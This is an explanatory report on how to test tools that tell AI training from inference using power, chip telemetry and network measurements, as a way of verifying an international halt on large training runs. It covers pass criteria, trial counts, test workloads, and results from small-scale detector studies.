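# Validating AI workload verification tools without running frontier-scale training

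## What must be tested, and what a halt takes away

Some AI governance proposals would have states agree to stop training large new AI models while people keep using existing ones. The same chips can usually do both, so such an agreement depends on *AI workload verification*. This means tools that let an outsider use measurements, such as a computing cluster's electricity use, to work out whether the cluster is training a model or running a finished one. Testing these tools properly requires examples of large training runs, which the agreement would forbid.

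The *operator* runs the chips and may have a reason to hide training. The *verifier*, which may well be a rival government, must establish what the chips are doing without trusting the operator. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, distinguishes this task from checking a computer system that one controls. The verifier faces all the same technical difficulties, but does not control the system and has only the operator's signals of compliance. A *workload detector* is any method the verifier uses to infer the kind of work from a measured signal.

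### One step of training

A modern AI model consists mainly of *weights*, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. *Training* is computation that changes those numbers. *Inference* is running the finished model to produce outputs, without changing the weights. A chatbot does inference when it answers a question.

Training repeats one step a great many times. Each chip (usually a GPU, a processor that does many multiplications at once) takes its own share of a batch of examples. In the *forward pass* it runs the examples through the model and measures how far the predictions fall from the right answers. In the *backward pass* it works back through the model and computes the *gradient*, which gives for each weight the amount by which the error would change if that weight went up slightly. Each chip has processed only its own examples, so the chips now exchange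 their gradients. With N chips, and g₁ to g_N for their gradients, they form the average

ḡ = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

and the *weight update* then moves every weight a short distance in the direction that reduces the error:

w_new = w_old − η ḡ

where η is a small number that sets the length of the move. Real runs use more elaborate update rules, and they often divide the model as well as the examples among the chips, but the basic cycle is the same.

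Inference needs only the forward pass. It has no backward pass, no gradients to exchange and no update. (A large model spread over several chips still makes those chips pass intermediate results to one another, so traffic between chips is not proof of training.)

The clearest trace of these differences is in the power draw. The forward and backward passes work the chips hard, and the draw falls during the exchange of gradients, when the chips are communicating more than computing. The whole cycle lasts about a second, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. In the model of training power they take from Ko and Zhu, a run repeats this cycle 0.5 to 1.5 times a second. Power stays high for 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle, then drops by roughly 30 per cent of its peak for the remainder. Thousands of chips do this in unison, so the swing is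 large enough to cause problems for data centre and power grid operators.

During inference, the amount of work changes irregularly because requests arrive at random and the serving software adds them to the batch and removes them at every step. The power can fluctuate as strongly as in training, but the fluctuation spreads over many frequencies instead of concentrating near one. Kimpson and colleagues based this model of inference on how serving software schedules work and chose the size of the fluctuations themselves; they did not measure them in a working data centre.

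Training and inference also use memory differently. During training, a chip has to hold the weights, the gradients, usually some running averages that the update rule needs, and the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. During inference, it holds the weights and a store of what it has already computed for each conversation. A verifier outside the chip cannot observe this difference directly.

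In RCR Wireless' *How AI workloads are changing the rules of testing in data centers* (2026), Stephen Douglas of Spirent, which sells network-testing equipment, says that training sends heavy, continuous traffic between servers, and that even a small loss of data can upset their synchronisation. He says inference brings a very large number of connections, of widely varying size, in unpredictable bursts. This is a vendor's account of what its customers face, without measurements, but it fits the structure of a training step.

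### Where a verifier can measure

An inspector in the same room as a computer learns "essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. These tools can go in several places, and the places that give the most detail generally also require the most trust.

The most detailed readings come from counters on the chip, which measure power, memory use and how busy the chip is, typically about once a second. NVIDIA's *Real-Time Performance Monitoring and Faster Debugging with NCCL Inspector and Prometheus* describes a program that also logs the type, size and bandwidth of exchanges between GPUs, which would be a nearly ideal record of gradient traffic. But the operator installs this program, switches it on and chooses where the log is saved, so a verifier who relies on the log has to trust the operator's own machine.

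A probe can also sit a step further out, on the cable that feeds a single chip. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses a coil clamped around the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU, and takes nearly 200,000 readings a second. The verifier owns the probe, and the operator controls all the software on the chip. The experiment assumes that the operator cannot touch the probe. In a working data centre, somebody would have to enforce this for every server that carries a probe.

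Network links are harder to classify. Kimpson and colleagues count *taps*, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, among the channels that require trust in the operator's hardware or staff. Whether a tap requires this trust seems to depend on who builds and installs it, since *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a statement by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, includes tap design in the firm's own verification work. Even a verifier's own tap covers only the cable it sits on, so the verifier must also know that no other cable carries the traffic. The measurement must also be made inside the building because, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out, gradient exchange stays on the cluster's internal network and is invisible from outside.

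The last option is a power meter at the input to a rack or to the whole facility. Kimpson and colleagues favour this point because a verifier could clamp a meter on the input cable of an existing building and secure it against tampering. However, a meter there gives less detail. They expect it to take about ten readings a second, and it records the total power drawn by everything behind it, smoothed by the power equipment in between.

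Some trust is still needed here, because the meter measures only the electricity that passes through it. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that an operator can generate power off the grid. It also warns that a load of about 10 megawatts, which a cluster equivalent to 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips would draw, does not by itself identify a site as an AI facility. The detector therefore has to rely on the pattern of power draw over time.

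Proposals to use such measurements came before the experiments. Shavit suggested in 2023 that chips log their activity so that a verifier could later audit the log and re-run parts of the work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also discussed re-running work and added several ways to classify it from outside. One was to limit bandwidth. A group of 128 chips might have fast links to each other but an outside connection that could carry the text of answers and was too slow for the gradients of a training run. They thought classification from power draw alone was "likely difficult" against a determined state, but perhaps feasible if the verifier got temporary access to the operator's code and could record correctly labelled examples. In 2025 Baker and colleagues proposed that the verifier record the patterns of permitted work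 on its own hardware and compare them with patterns from the operator's chips.

Scher and Thiergart also judged that most of the approaches they surveyed would need years of research and development. They did the work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which later published a plain-language version. MIRI's *Summary* repeats the main worry that indirect methods are hard to make robust against an operator who cheats, and that advances in distributed training will make this harder.

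### The halt and its ceiling

A *halt* is an agreed ban on AI training runs above a stated size, called the *training ceiling*. Smaller runs and the use of existing models may continue. Size is measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, so training a model with 70 billion weights on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP.

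The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written with commentary for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit would be 10²³ FLOP for *post-training* (further training of a model after its main run) and for any training of models older than the treaty. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and would be monitored. Smaller runs would need no approval. The limits are the drafters' best guesses and open to negotiation, but they are strict by present standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 somewhere between 50 and 100 models had passed the proposed 10²⁴ limit.

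The draft also requires any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose this figure with the ceiling in mind. On somewhat optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴. At equal efficiency, 10,000 H100s would reach the ceiling in about 28 hours and 100,000 in under three hours, so a verifier who checked once a month could miss an entire banned run.

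The draft therefore demands continuous verification at declared sites. It lists possible methods, including inspectors, cameras, mechanisms on the chips, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and re-running work that the operator has declared. If the treaty's technical body judges that these methods cannot give sufficient assurance, the chips must be switched off and stay off, under observation. Permitted work would stop too, so a poorly validated detector does harm even when nobody cheats.

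### The missing test cases

Suppose a detector has watched a cluster for a month of the halt and raised no alarm. Either the operator has not been training, or the detector cannot recognise training on that cluster. Let D be the chance of an alarm during the month if training is going on, and F the chance of an alarm if it is not. A silent month then multiplies the odds that the operator is training by

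(1 − D) / (1 − F)

If D is 99 per cent and F is 1 per cent, the odds fall to about a hundredth of what they were. If D is no higher than F, the odds do not fall at all, and the month of silence is worthless as evidence. The verifier can measure F during a halt, because permitted work is plentiful. Measuring D requires cases in which the verifier knows that training is going on, and the halt bans those cases for large runs.

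A *signature check* can be built without an example of training, but testing whether it works requires one. It uses only recordings of permitted work and flags whatever looks unlike them. Kimpson deliberately produced a blind signature check by leaving some of the permitted work out of the recordings that define normal behaviour. It raised no alarm on permitted work and missed all the hidden training in the test. The failure was exposed by a *positive control*, a known case of training given to a detector to check that it still raises an alarm.

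The halt does not remove every such case, at least under the draft by Scher and colleagues. The draft's ceiling limits the number of operations but not the number of chips that perform them. Ten thousand H100s training for one hour would use about 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, which is well under the ceiling but high enough to need the inspectors' approval. So a short burst of training on a large cluster could be legal. But nobody may keep a run of that size going for days or weeks, through the slowdowns, breakdowns and restarts that come with it. Nobody will ever have done so on chips that reach the market after the halt begins.

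How much this matters depends on what one wants to show. The easiest question to settle is whether the signal exists. Anyone with a chip and a probe can run a small training job and some inference, and see whether the traces differ. Kimpson's 23.4 hours of recordings came from a test like this, using one chip and a model with 168 million weights, and no ceiling proposed so far would forbid it.

Whether the signal survives at large scale is a separate question, and small trials can make it look either harder or easier to detect than it would be. A single chip has no other chips to exchange gradients with, so its trace lacks the dip in power that a facility meter would be used to detect. But it also lacks the other jobs, smoothing and variable pace of a big cluster, which make the dip harder to find. Kimpson and colleagues' evidence on this point is simulated, as every power trace in their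 paper comes from a model rather than a measured facility with many GPUs.

An operator can also try to hide training by inserting pauses, varying the work from step to step, or alternating training with inference on the same chips. A detector might pass a test on the largest honest training run in the world and still fail against a modest disguise, so even free access to frontier-scale training would not be enough to test for this. The test needs people who try to beat the detector, and they can do much of that work on a few chips. Kimpson tested five disguises, but not an operator who adjusts the disguise after studying the detector.

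At the end of 2026 the tools are prototypes, and the published tests have used far less hardware than a frontier-scale cluster. Amodo is building a pilot on a single rack of H200s to check declared work by recomputing it. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a testbed of H100 servers where a government-funded red team (people whose job is to defeat the tools) controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. By comparison, the largest AI data centres hold the equivalent of more than 100,000 H100s. Interest in the tools has grown faster than the equipment for testing them. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers came to a one-day meeting in May on how third parties can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. In July, people inside the AI companies called in a letter for internationally coordinated work on such tools (Fortune, 2026).

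In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that none of these verification tools is ready to deploy. If that is right, a treaty signed today to pause training would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites until the tools were good enough for the data centres to restart.

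## Setting the pass mark and choosing the test workloads

Evaluators must write down what a detector has to do before they test it. Suppose the operator of a cluster of 10,000 H100s declares that the cluster only serves a fixed list of models, and the verifier reads a power meter at the cluster's power input. To pass, the detector must have at least a 95 per cent chance of raising an alarm within 12 hours of the start of any training run on course to exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, and it must raise fewer than one false alarm a year.

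Changing any part of that claim changes the test. Scher and Thiergart define the goal as keeping total training computation below an agreed threshold. A detector that recognises training of any size serves a different goal, because small runs stay legal during a halt and someone would have to work out which alarms they caused. The 12-hour figure depends on the hardware. This cluster would reach the threshold in about 28 hours, so an alarm after two days would come too late. On a cluster a tenth the size, the same alarm would leave more than a week to act.

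The claim must also specify the type of operator. Kimpson and colleagues distinguish between compliant operators, who run only declared work, benign operators, who train without trying to hide it, and concealing operators, who do try to hide it. Their concealing operator knows the detector, its threshold and the type of meter, and controls everything behind the meter. They exclude operators who tamper with the meter or give up synchronised training steps. The claim should include such exclusions, because other measures, such as seals on the meter, then have to cover them. Scher and Thiergart assume a well-resourced state, so a pass against a benign operator would be of little use for a treaty.

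### Windows, episodes and runs

Detectors score short stretches of signal called *windows*. In Kimpson's experiment on one H200, a window lasted five seconds and counted as training only if it contained at least one complete weight update. He excluded windows containing only part of an update from the detection rates. His rate per window is therefore the chance that the detector flags a window containing at least one complete update.

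He also counted *episodes*, continuous stretches of hidden training lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. An alarm started when the detector flagged three of five consecutive windows, and an episode counted as caught if the alarm was on at any point between its start and five seconds after its end. For 47 of the 188 episodes, the alarm was already on when the episode began. Kimpson counted these as caught only because the alarm was mostly off between episodes. Without that condition, a detector whose alarm was always on would have scored 100 per cent.

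A treaty is mainly concerned with whole runs. Kimpson and colleagues cut a simulated day of power readings into 288 windows of five minutes and combined the scores into one verdict. They compared each window's score with the scores of 5,000 windows from a simulated facility where inference had replaced the main training run, and computed

p = (1 + number of those 5,000 that score at least as high) / 5,001

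e = 1 / (2√p)

They then multiplied the e-values of successive windows and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. This keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 0.1 per cent however long the verifier watches, provided the windows are independent when no hidden run is present. A window that exceeds all 5,000 has an e-value of about 35, so two in a row trigger an alarm after ten minutes. A median window has a p-value of 0.5 and multiplies the product by 0.71.

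This last property causes a practical problem. Over a day of permitted work, the product typically shrinks by a factor of about 10²⁴, and a run that starts the next morning must make up that whole deficit before it can trigger an alarm. The simulated tests avoided this problem because each started at the same time as its run. A real verifier would have to restart the product regularly and accept a new 0.1 per cent risk of a false alarm each time. With daily restarts, each meter would raise a false alarm roughly once every 2.7 years, so a thousand meters would raise about one a day.

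### How many trials

Suppose a detector catches every one of n hidden runs. If its true detection rate were only 95 per cent, the chance of such a clean sheet would be 0.95ⁿ. That chance falls below 5 per cent at n = 59, so 59 independent trials without a miss show a detection rate of at least 95 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For a rate of 99 per cent the number is 299. A miss does not have to mean failure, but it raises the price:

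| Misses allowed | Trials to show 95% detection | Trials to show 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. A developer who misses one run in 59, repairs the detector and retests it on the same 59 has shown only that the repair worked on those runs. Kimpson acknowledges a related limit in his own work. He measured detection of most disguises on the recordings he had used for development, so only the false-alarm rates and the continuous monitor's results come from held-out data.

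The limit a test can place on the false alarm rate depends on how many hours the detector runs on legitimate workloads, rather than on the number of trials. If false alarms arrive at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in E hours is e^(−λE). This falls to 5 per cent when λE is about 3, so E hours without a false alarm give a 95 per cent upper bound of 3/E per hour. Kimpson's detector raised no false alarm in 0.475 hours of declared text generation, which gives an upper bound of 6.3 an hour, or about 55,000 a year.

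By the same formula, showing fewer than one false alarm per cluster-year takes three cluster-years without a false alarm. One false alarm in that time raises the requirement to about 4.7 cluster-years. A verifier could watch 36 clusters for a month instead of one cluster for three years, which is quicker but misses anything that happens only in the other eleven months of the year.

A low false-alarm rate per window can still produce many false alarms. At a rate of 1 per cent, five-minute windows produce 2.9 false alarms a day on each meter, or over a thousand a year, if every flagged window counts as an alarm. If an operator makes one real attempt in that year, an inspector who answers an alarm has about one chance in a thousand of finding it. Limiting false alarms to one a year with single windows would require a rate of about 1 in 105,000.

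The number of alarms a treaty can tolerate depends on how the verifier responds to each one. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation. Querying the operator takes little enough effort to do every week, but sending a foreign inspection team into a data centre is too burdensome to do that often. After ten inspections that find nothing, a verifier may stop sending teams.

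### Trials that are not independent

All of this arithmetic assumes that one trial's result carries no information about the next. The published recordings seldom meet that condition.

Kimpson's monitor starts a new five-second window every second, so neighbouring windows share four seconds of signal and are not independent. A half-second disturbance falls into several consecutive windows and can satisfy the three-of-five rule by itself. Kimpson notes that the overlap makes his bound of 6.3 an hour approximate.

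Repeats of one set-up have the same weakness. His 188 episodes, all caught, come from seven recordings made on one day, with one chip and one small model. If the episodes were independent, they would show a detection rate of at least 98.4 per cent. If the episodes in each recording are either all caught or all missed, there are only seven trials, and seven successes show only that the rate is at least 65 per cent. The correct lower bound is presumably somewhere between these figures, and more episodes from the same day would not show where.

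Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, dealt with this more carefully. They recorded 17 language models on one H200, ten times in each configuration, reloading the model each time. To test the detector on unfamiliar models, they put all recordings of a model in either the training set or the test set, so the detector was never tested on a model it had trained on. For a claim about unfamiliar models, the number of independent trials is still closer to 17 than to 170. At 95 per cent confidence, a perfect score on 17 trials shows a success rate of at least 84 per cent, while a perfect score on 170 independent trials would show at least 98 per cent.

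Windows from a single run can mislead even more. Under the strongest disguise that Kimpson and colleagues simulated, the detector flagged 27 per cent of windows, yet 13 per cent of runs went undetected for the whole day. Had the flagged windows been spread evenly, every run would have produced about 78 a day, against three for permitted work, and would have been easy to detect. But each run kept the same rhythm throughout, and the detector flagged very few windows at some rhythms. In 15 of the 200 runs, it flagged 2 per cent or fewer.

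Dependence also limits what a second detector adds. The chance that both miss a run is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

If detectors A and B each miss 10 per cent of runs and their misses are independent, the pair misses 1 per cent. If both miss the same runs, the pair still misses 10 per cent, and the verifier has to deal with false alarms from both. Gargiulo and Kulp's hardest case was a disguise that mixes small weight updates into inference. They report that a version of it was also the hardest case for Rahman and Tajdari, who classified the chip's own slower readings. Combining these detectors would therefore help less than their separate scores suggest.

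A training method that exchanges gradients rarely could weaken both a power meter and a limit on network traffic, although they look like a better pair. The facility meter detects the dip in power draw caused by the gradient exchange, and the network limit targets the same exchange. Finding out how often they fail together requires running both detectors on the same trials and counting the runs that both miss.

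### Detection goals in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have had to decide how much cheating they must detect, and how fast. The IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a *significant quantity* as the approximate amount of material from which the manufacture of a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The *conversion time* is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal weapon components. It is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and up to a year for low-enriched uranium.

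For each route to a weapon, the agency can then set a performance target, such as a required probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given period. It distinguishes *abrupt diversion*, where the state takes the whole quantity at once, from *protracted diversion*, where the state takes it in small amounts over time. Its standard criteria for facilities also assume that the state may already have the means to convert any material it diverts.

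Much of this carries over to AI verification, with the training ceiling in place of the significant quantity. A verifier can likewise assume that the operator already has the code, the data and a way to disguise the training. The pass mark also needs separate targets for fast and slow cheating, because a detector that easily finds a fast run may miss a slow one. Ten thousand H100s training at full speed reach the ceiling in 28 hours, while the same cluster takes 23 days if it spends 5 per cent of its time on training.

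The timing of nuclear safeguards does not carry over to training runs. Stolen plutonium still needs at least days of work to become a weapon, which gives inspectors some time after the theft. A training run has no such interval, because the model exists as soon as the run ends, and the largest clusters can finish a run within hours. Inspectors also cannot go back and measure a computation that nobody recorded, as they can reweigh a store of plutonium. For the largest clusters, the target would therefore have to be a detector that runs continuously and raises an alarm well below the ceiling, perhaps at a tenth of it.

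### The training workloads

Gargiulo and Kulp's collection is a good starting point for a test set. It covers 17 models with 4 to 21 billion weights, including *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of their weights for each token. They recorded each model during inference and three kinds of training, added 25 non-AI workloads (counting the idle chip as one), and recorded every model under four disguises, for a total of 1,610 recordings. All the recordings come from a single chip, so the set contains no exchange of gradients between chips and no large pretraining run.

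The test set has to include *pretraining*, the long first run that produces a new model, because it is the main thing the ceiling forbids. During a halt, the tests can include only small or short pretraining runs. *Full fine-tuning* continues to train all the weights of an existing model and can look different from outside. In the power model that Kimpson and colleagues use, its power cycle is slower than that of pretraining, repeating 0.3 to 0.7 times a second, and power falls by about 80 per cent of its peak, compared with 30 per cent in pretraining. The test set should also include both kinds of training with *gradient accumulation*, where the chips add up the gradients of several small batches before they update the weights. An operator can use it to make updates less frequent or to vary the time between them.

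*LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) is harder to place. It freezes the existing weights and trains a small addition to them. For a square table W of d × d weights, it learns two thin tables, B of size d × r and A of size r × d, and the model then uses

W + BA

For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, LoRA with rank 16 trains about 131,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8 per cent. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the weight update is the most distinctive feature of training in the power trace. LoRA updates so few weights that this part of the trace becomes very short.

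The amount of computation falls much less, because the forward and backward passes still go through the whole model. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts the computation for a LoRA update as 0.85 + 0.15f of that for a full update, where f is the share of weights trained. The 0.85 is an accounting assumption, but it is right that most of the computation remains. At f = 0.8 per cent, the operator still does 85 per cent of the computation but leaves a much fainter trace. LoRA limits what a run can change in the model, so it is an unlikely way to make a new frontier model, but it could work well for banned post-training of an old one. A test set without LoRA would overstate the performance of any detector that relies on the weight update.

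Training with rare synchronisation belongs in the test set because it could weaken limits on network traffic. In *DiLoCo*, for example, groups of chips train separately for many steps before combining their results. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) included it in their test of a traffic limit in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, with two machines each training an 8-billion-weight model for 500 steps between exchanges. They regard further progress in such methods as the main threat to traffic limits, and name two others that may need even less communication. The test set therefore has to grow as new methods appear.

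### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is now standard for improving a model's reasoning after pretraining, and most of a run looks like inference. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) describes the usual step. The model generates answers to a batch of prompts, often thousands at a time, and a checker or a second model scores them. The chips then use the scores to compute a loss, run the backward pass and update the weights. The updated model generates the next answers.

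Generation takes most of the time in each reinforcement learning step. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects measurements of about 70 per cent, 85 per cent and, with long outputs, over 90 per cent. *SortedRL* (2026) also reports 70 per cent, for answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and says the generation phase for a 32-billion-weight model typically lasts 15 to 20 minutes. The share is lower in some small runs. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) measured at least half for a model with 1.5 billion weights.

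These are mostly shares of time, which can differ greatly from shares of FLOP. By the usual rule of thumb, generating a token takes two FLOP per weight and training on it takes six. If the run trains once on every token it generates, generation accounts for only a quarter of the FLOP. Generation takes so long because the chip spends much of that time fetching weights from memory. A detector could therefore register apparent inference for 80 per cent of the day, even though the chips did three quarters of their arithmetic in the remaining 20 per cent.

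Whether the generated answers count towards the ceiling depends on how the ceiling is defined. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to weight updates, with specific exclusions. They warn that methods which rely heavily on inference make the phases of a model's life harder to separate. If generation counts, a verifier who measures only the updates will underestimate the run's compute, whereas excluding it gives the operator a reason to shift as much work as possible into generation.

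Reinforcement learning also shows why the unit of detection matters. Suppose generation lasts 20 minutes and the update phase five. Under Kimpson's rule, the five-second windows during generation don't count as training because they contain no update. A detector could therefore score 100 per cent per window without identifying most of the run as training. The full 25-minute cycle is also far too slow for the range that Kimpson and colleagues search, 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second, although shorter cycles may appear within the update phase.

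The alternation between generation and training can disappear too. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes software for large reinforcement-learning jobs with a mode in which some chips keep generating while others train, so total power need not rise and fall with each step. The software still copies the new weights to the generating chips after every training step. Ordinary serving rarely involves this, so repeated copying of a whole model may be a better sign of reinforcement learning than anything in the power trace.

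A test set should include both versions, and a third in which generation and updates take place on separate clusters. The best comparison for each is a workload with the same generation and scoring but no model updates. Companies evaluate finished models this way, so that workload would be permitted. A detector that cannot distinguish it from the training version has not detected reinforcement learning, however well it does on pretraining.

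### The permitted workloads

The false-alarm rate depends on which permitted workloads are in the test set, and too narrow a selection will make the rate look lower than it is. Even text inference has two phases that load a chip differently. In *prefill*, the model reads the prompt, and its speed is limited by computing speed. In *decode*, it generates the answer one token at a time, and its speed is limited by memory. When Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings that defined declared work, his detector flagged every window of prefill. His test day contained no prefill, so the low false-alarm rates from that day do not cover it.

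Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested text, image and video generation. All three stayed below the traffic limit once running, but loading the model onto the chips exceeded it. A test that begins after loading would miss this source of false alarms, and in a working data centre models load whenever a server restarts.

Some permitted work has a regular cycle like that of training. Kimpson and colleagues give the examples of servers that only do prefill and large offline jobs, such as evaluating a model on thousands of questions. They also measured an oscillation of 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second that came from an A100 chip's own power management and appeared whenever the load varied. An operator running only inference could therefore set off an alarm through the hardware's normal behaviour.

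The test set needs a separate category for legal experiments. A research cluster might have dozens of training runs going at once, all small enough to need no approval, and a detector that could only identify them as training would be useless there. Kimpson and colleagues included four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs in the background of every simulated trace, but gave these only a tenth of the peak power. They acknowledge that working out which run a signal belongs to, and how large that run is, requires more information. A harder test would compare fifty legal runs with one banned run that uses the same number of chips.

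The last group of test workloads is non-AI computing. Kimpson used large matrix multiplications, programs limited by memory speed, and loads that rise and fall regularly. The group should also include scientific simulations, because many of them alternate between computing and exchanging data, much as training does.

A test set should include hard cases as well as clear ones, even though clear cases are easy to record. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 he used to set his detector's alarm threshold, the detector stopped catching training that ran alongside inference on the same chip. It still flagged over 99 per cent of undisguised training, so it would have passed a test that used only undisguised training, despite missing the case it was meant to catch.

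### When a pass expires

A pass applies only to the chips, software and disguises tested. A new type of chip should void it, because power management, memory speed and the links between chips all affect the signal. Gargiulo and Kulp say it is not yet established whether their results carry over to other devices. For a power detector, a new power supply or a battery between the meter and the chips should also void a pass, even if the operator installed it to help the grid.

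New training methods affect the detection rate but not the false-alarm rate. A method that synchronises less often, or a published disguise that nobody had tried, requires new trials with hidden training. New serving software usually affects only the false-alarm rate. If an operator moves prefill to separate servers or starts to offer video, the verifier has to collect clean time again. If any change makes the verifier raise the alarm threshold, the verifier also has to measure the detection rate again.

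The passage of time alone can raise the rate at which a tool flags a workload. Kimpson built a reference from about four minutes of decode and tested it on recordings of decode from other days. It flagged 29 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent of the rest of the original recording, although the workload had the same name throughout. References recorded over several days did much better, but his recordings cover only five days, and a halt could last for years.

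The verifier can respond only to changes it knows about. IAEA rules require states to report any safeguards-relevant change in a facility's operating conditions and to submit an updated questionnaire when they plan a modification. A halt would need the same requirement for changes to chips, power equipment and serving software, with a retest before each change takes effect.

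## Small-scale trials of detectors that learn from examples of training

The most direct way to build a workload detector is to record many examples of both training and permitted work, and let a program find the differences. A halt would still allow this on a small scale. Two groups did this in 2026, on hardware ranging from a laptop to servers with eight data-centre GPUs, and both reported accuracies of 97 or 98 per cent. It is less clear how accurate their detectors would be on recordings made by anyone else.

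### Building the detector

The developer runs a workload of a known kind, such as fine-tuning a particular model, records the signal and labels the recording "training". After doing the same for inference and for non-AI work, the developer cuts the recordings into windows and reduces each window to a list of numbers called *features*. Some features describe the level of the signal, such as the average power. Others describe how it changes over time. One of these is the *autocorrelation* at a lag of k readings,

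r_k = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ (x_t − x̄)²

where x_t is the reading at time t and x̄ is the average over the window. If the power rises and falls every five seconds and the meter takes one reading a second, r₅ is high, because each reading resembles the one five seconds earlier. For irregular inference it is usually close to zero.

A *classifier* uses the features to decide whether a window contains training. Both groups used *random forests*, large sets of decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, such as whether r₅ is above 0.6, and the fitting program picks the questions that best separate the labelled examples. Each tree gets a different random selection of examples and features, so the trees tend to make different mistakes. The forest combines their votes into a probability that the window contains training. The developer then sets the probability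 that triggers an alarm, usually one half. A verifier worried about hidden training could set it lower and accept more false alarms.

Both groups used two forests in sequence, the first to separate AI work from everything else and the second to separate training from inference. They left absolute power levels out of the second forest's inputs because it might otherwise memorise how much power each chip draws during each job.

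A single simple measurement would not be enough to distinguish training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested the amount of arithmetic a chip does per byte moved to or from memory, which is high in training. Of the 286 configurations of non-training work they ran on an H100, 101 fell within the range for training, and some prefill configurations matched training almost exactly.

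### What to hold out

A forest can memorise the examples it was fitted to and score perfectly on them, so the developer has to test it on other recordings. In *five-fold cross-validation*, the developer divides the recordings into five groups, fits the forest on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been the test group. The score's meaning depends on how the developer forms the groups.

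At a minimum, all windows from one run must stay in the same group. Rahman and Tajdari used 30-second windows that started every 15 seconds, so each window shared half its readings with the next. If they had assigned windows to groups at random, they would have tested the forest partly on readings it had trained on. Holding out whole runs avoids this, but the forest may still have trained on other runs of the same workload. In that case, the score measures how well the detector recognises new runs of a workload it has already seen.

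A secret training run would probably produce a model that the verifier has never encountered. To test a detector for this case, the developer has to hold out every recording of a model, including those of its inference. Otherwise the detector could score well by recognising that particular model rather than training in general.

Testing a detector on a type of chip left out of its training data shows whether it is likely to work on new chips that arrive during a halt.

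Finally, the developer can hold out one method of concealment, training the forest on others and testing whether it catches the one it hasn't seen. This test comes closest to a treaty verifier's situation, but the developer also invented the held-out method, and a hostile state could come up with something quite different.

### Nine counters on nine types of chip

Rahman and Tajdari used readings that NVIDIA GPUs already provide through their management software. Nine counters measure how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the computer. They read the counters once a second, without slowing the GPU or inspecting the model or its data.

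The researchers made 1,404 recordings on nine GPU models from four hardware generations, ranging in size from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre GPU. Some experiments used servers with eight GPUs. The recordings covered 867 training runs, of which 421 were disguised, and some of the 867 trained models with 70 billion weights. Another 352 recordings were of inference, and 185 were of non-AI work such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining.

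The whole collection took about 65 hours to record, so the average run lasted less than three minutes. That is long enough to show the rhythm of a job, but not the interruptions and restarts of a weeks-long run. The inference runs also did not include a service handling many users at once, a gap that Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge.

The forest classified each window using 166 features. On whole runs held out for testing, it classified 98.2 per cent of windows correctly as training or not training. It caught 98.9 per cent of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of the others. These figures must include disguised runs, although the paper presents them as the result without disguises, because they cover 1,396 runs and only 983 were undisguised.

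At that false-alarm rate, the detector would flag about 88 of the 2,880 daily windows from a chip that ran only permitted work. Combining windows would help less if the errors came mostly from a few workloads, because a chip running one of those might be flagged all day.

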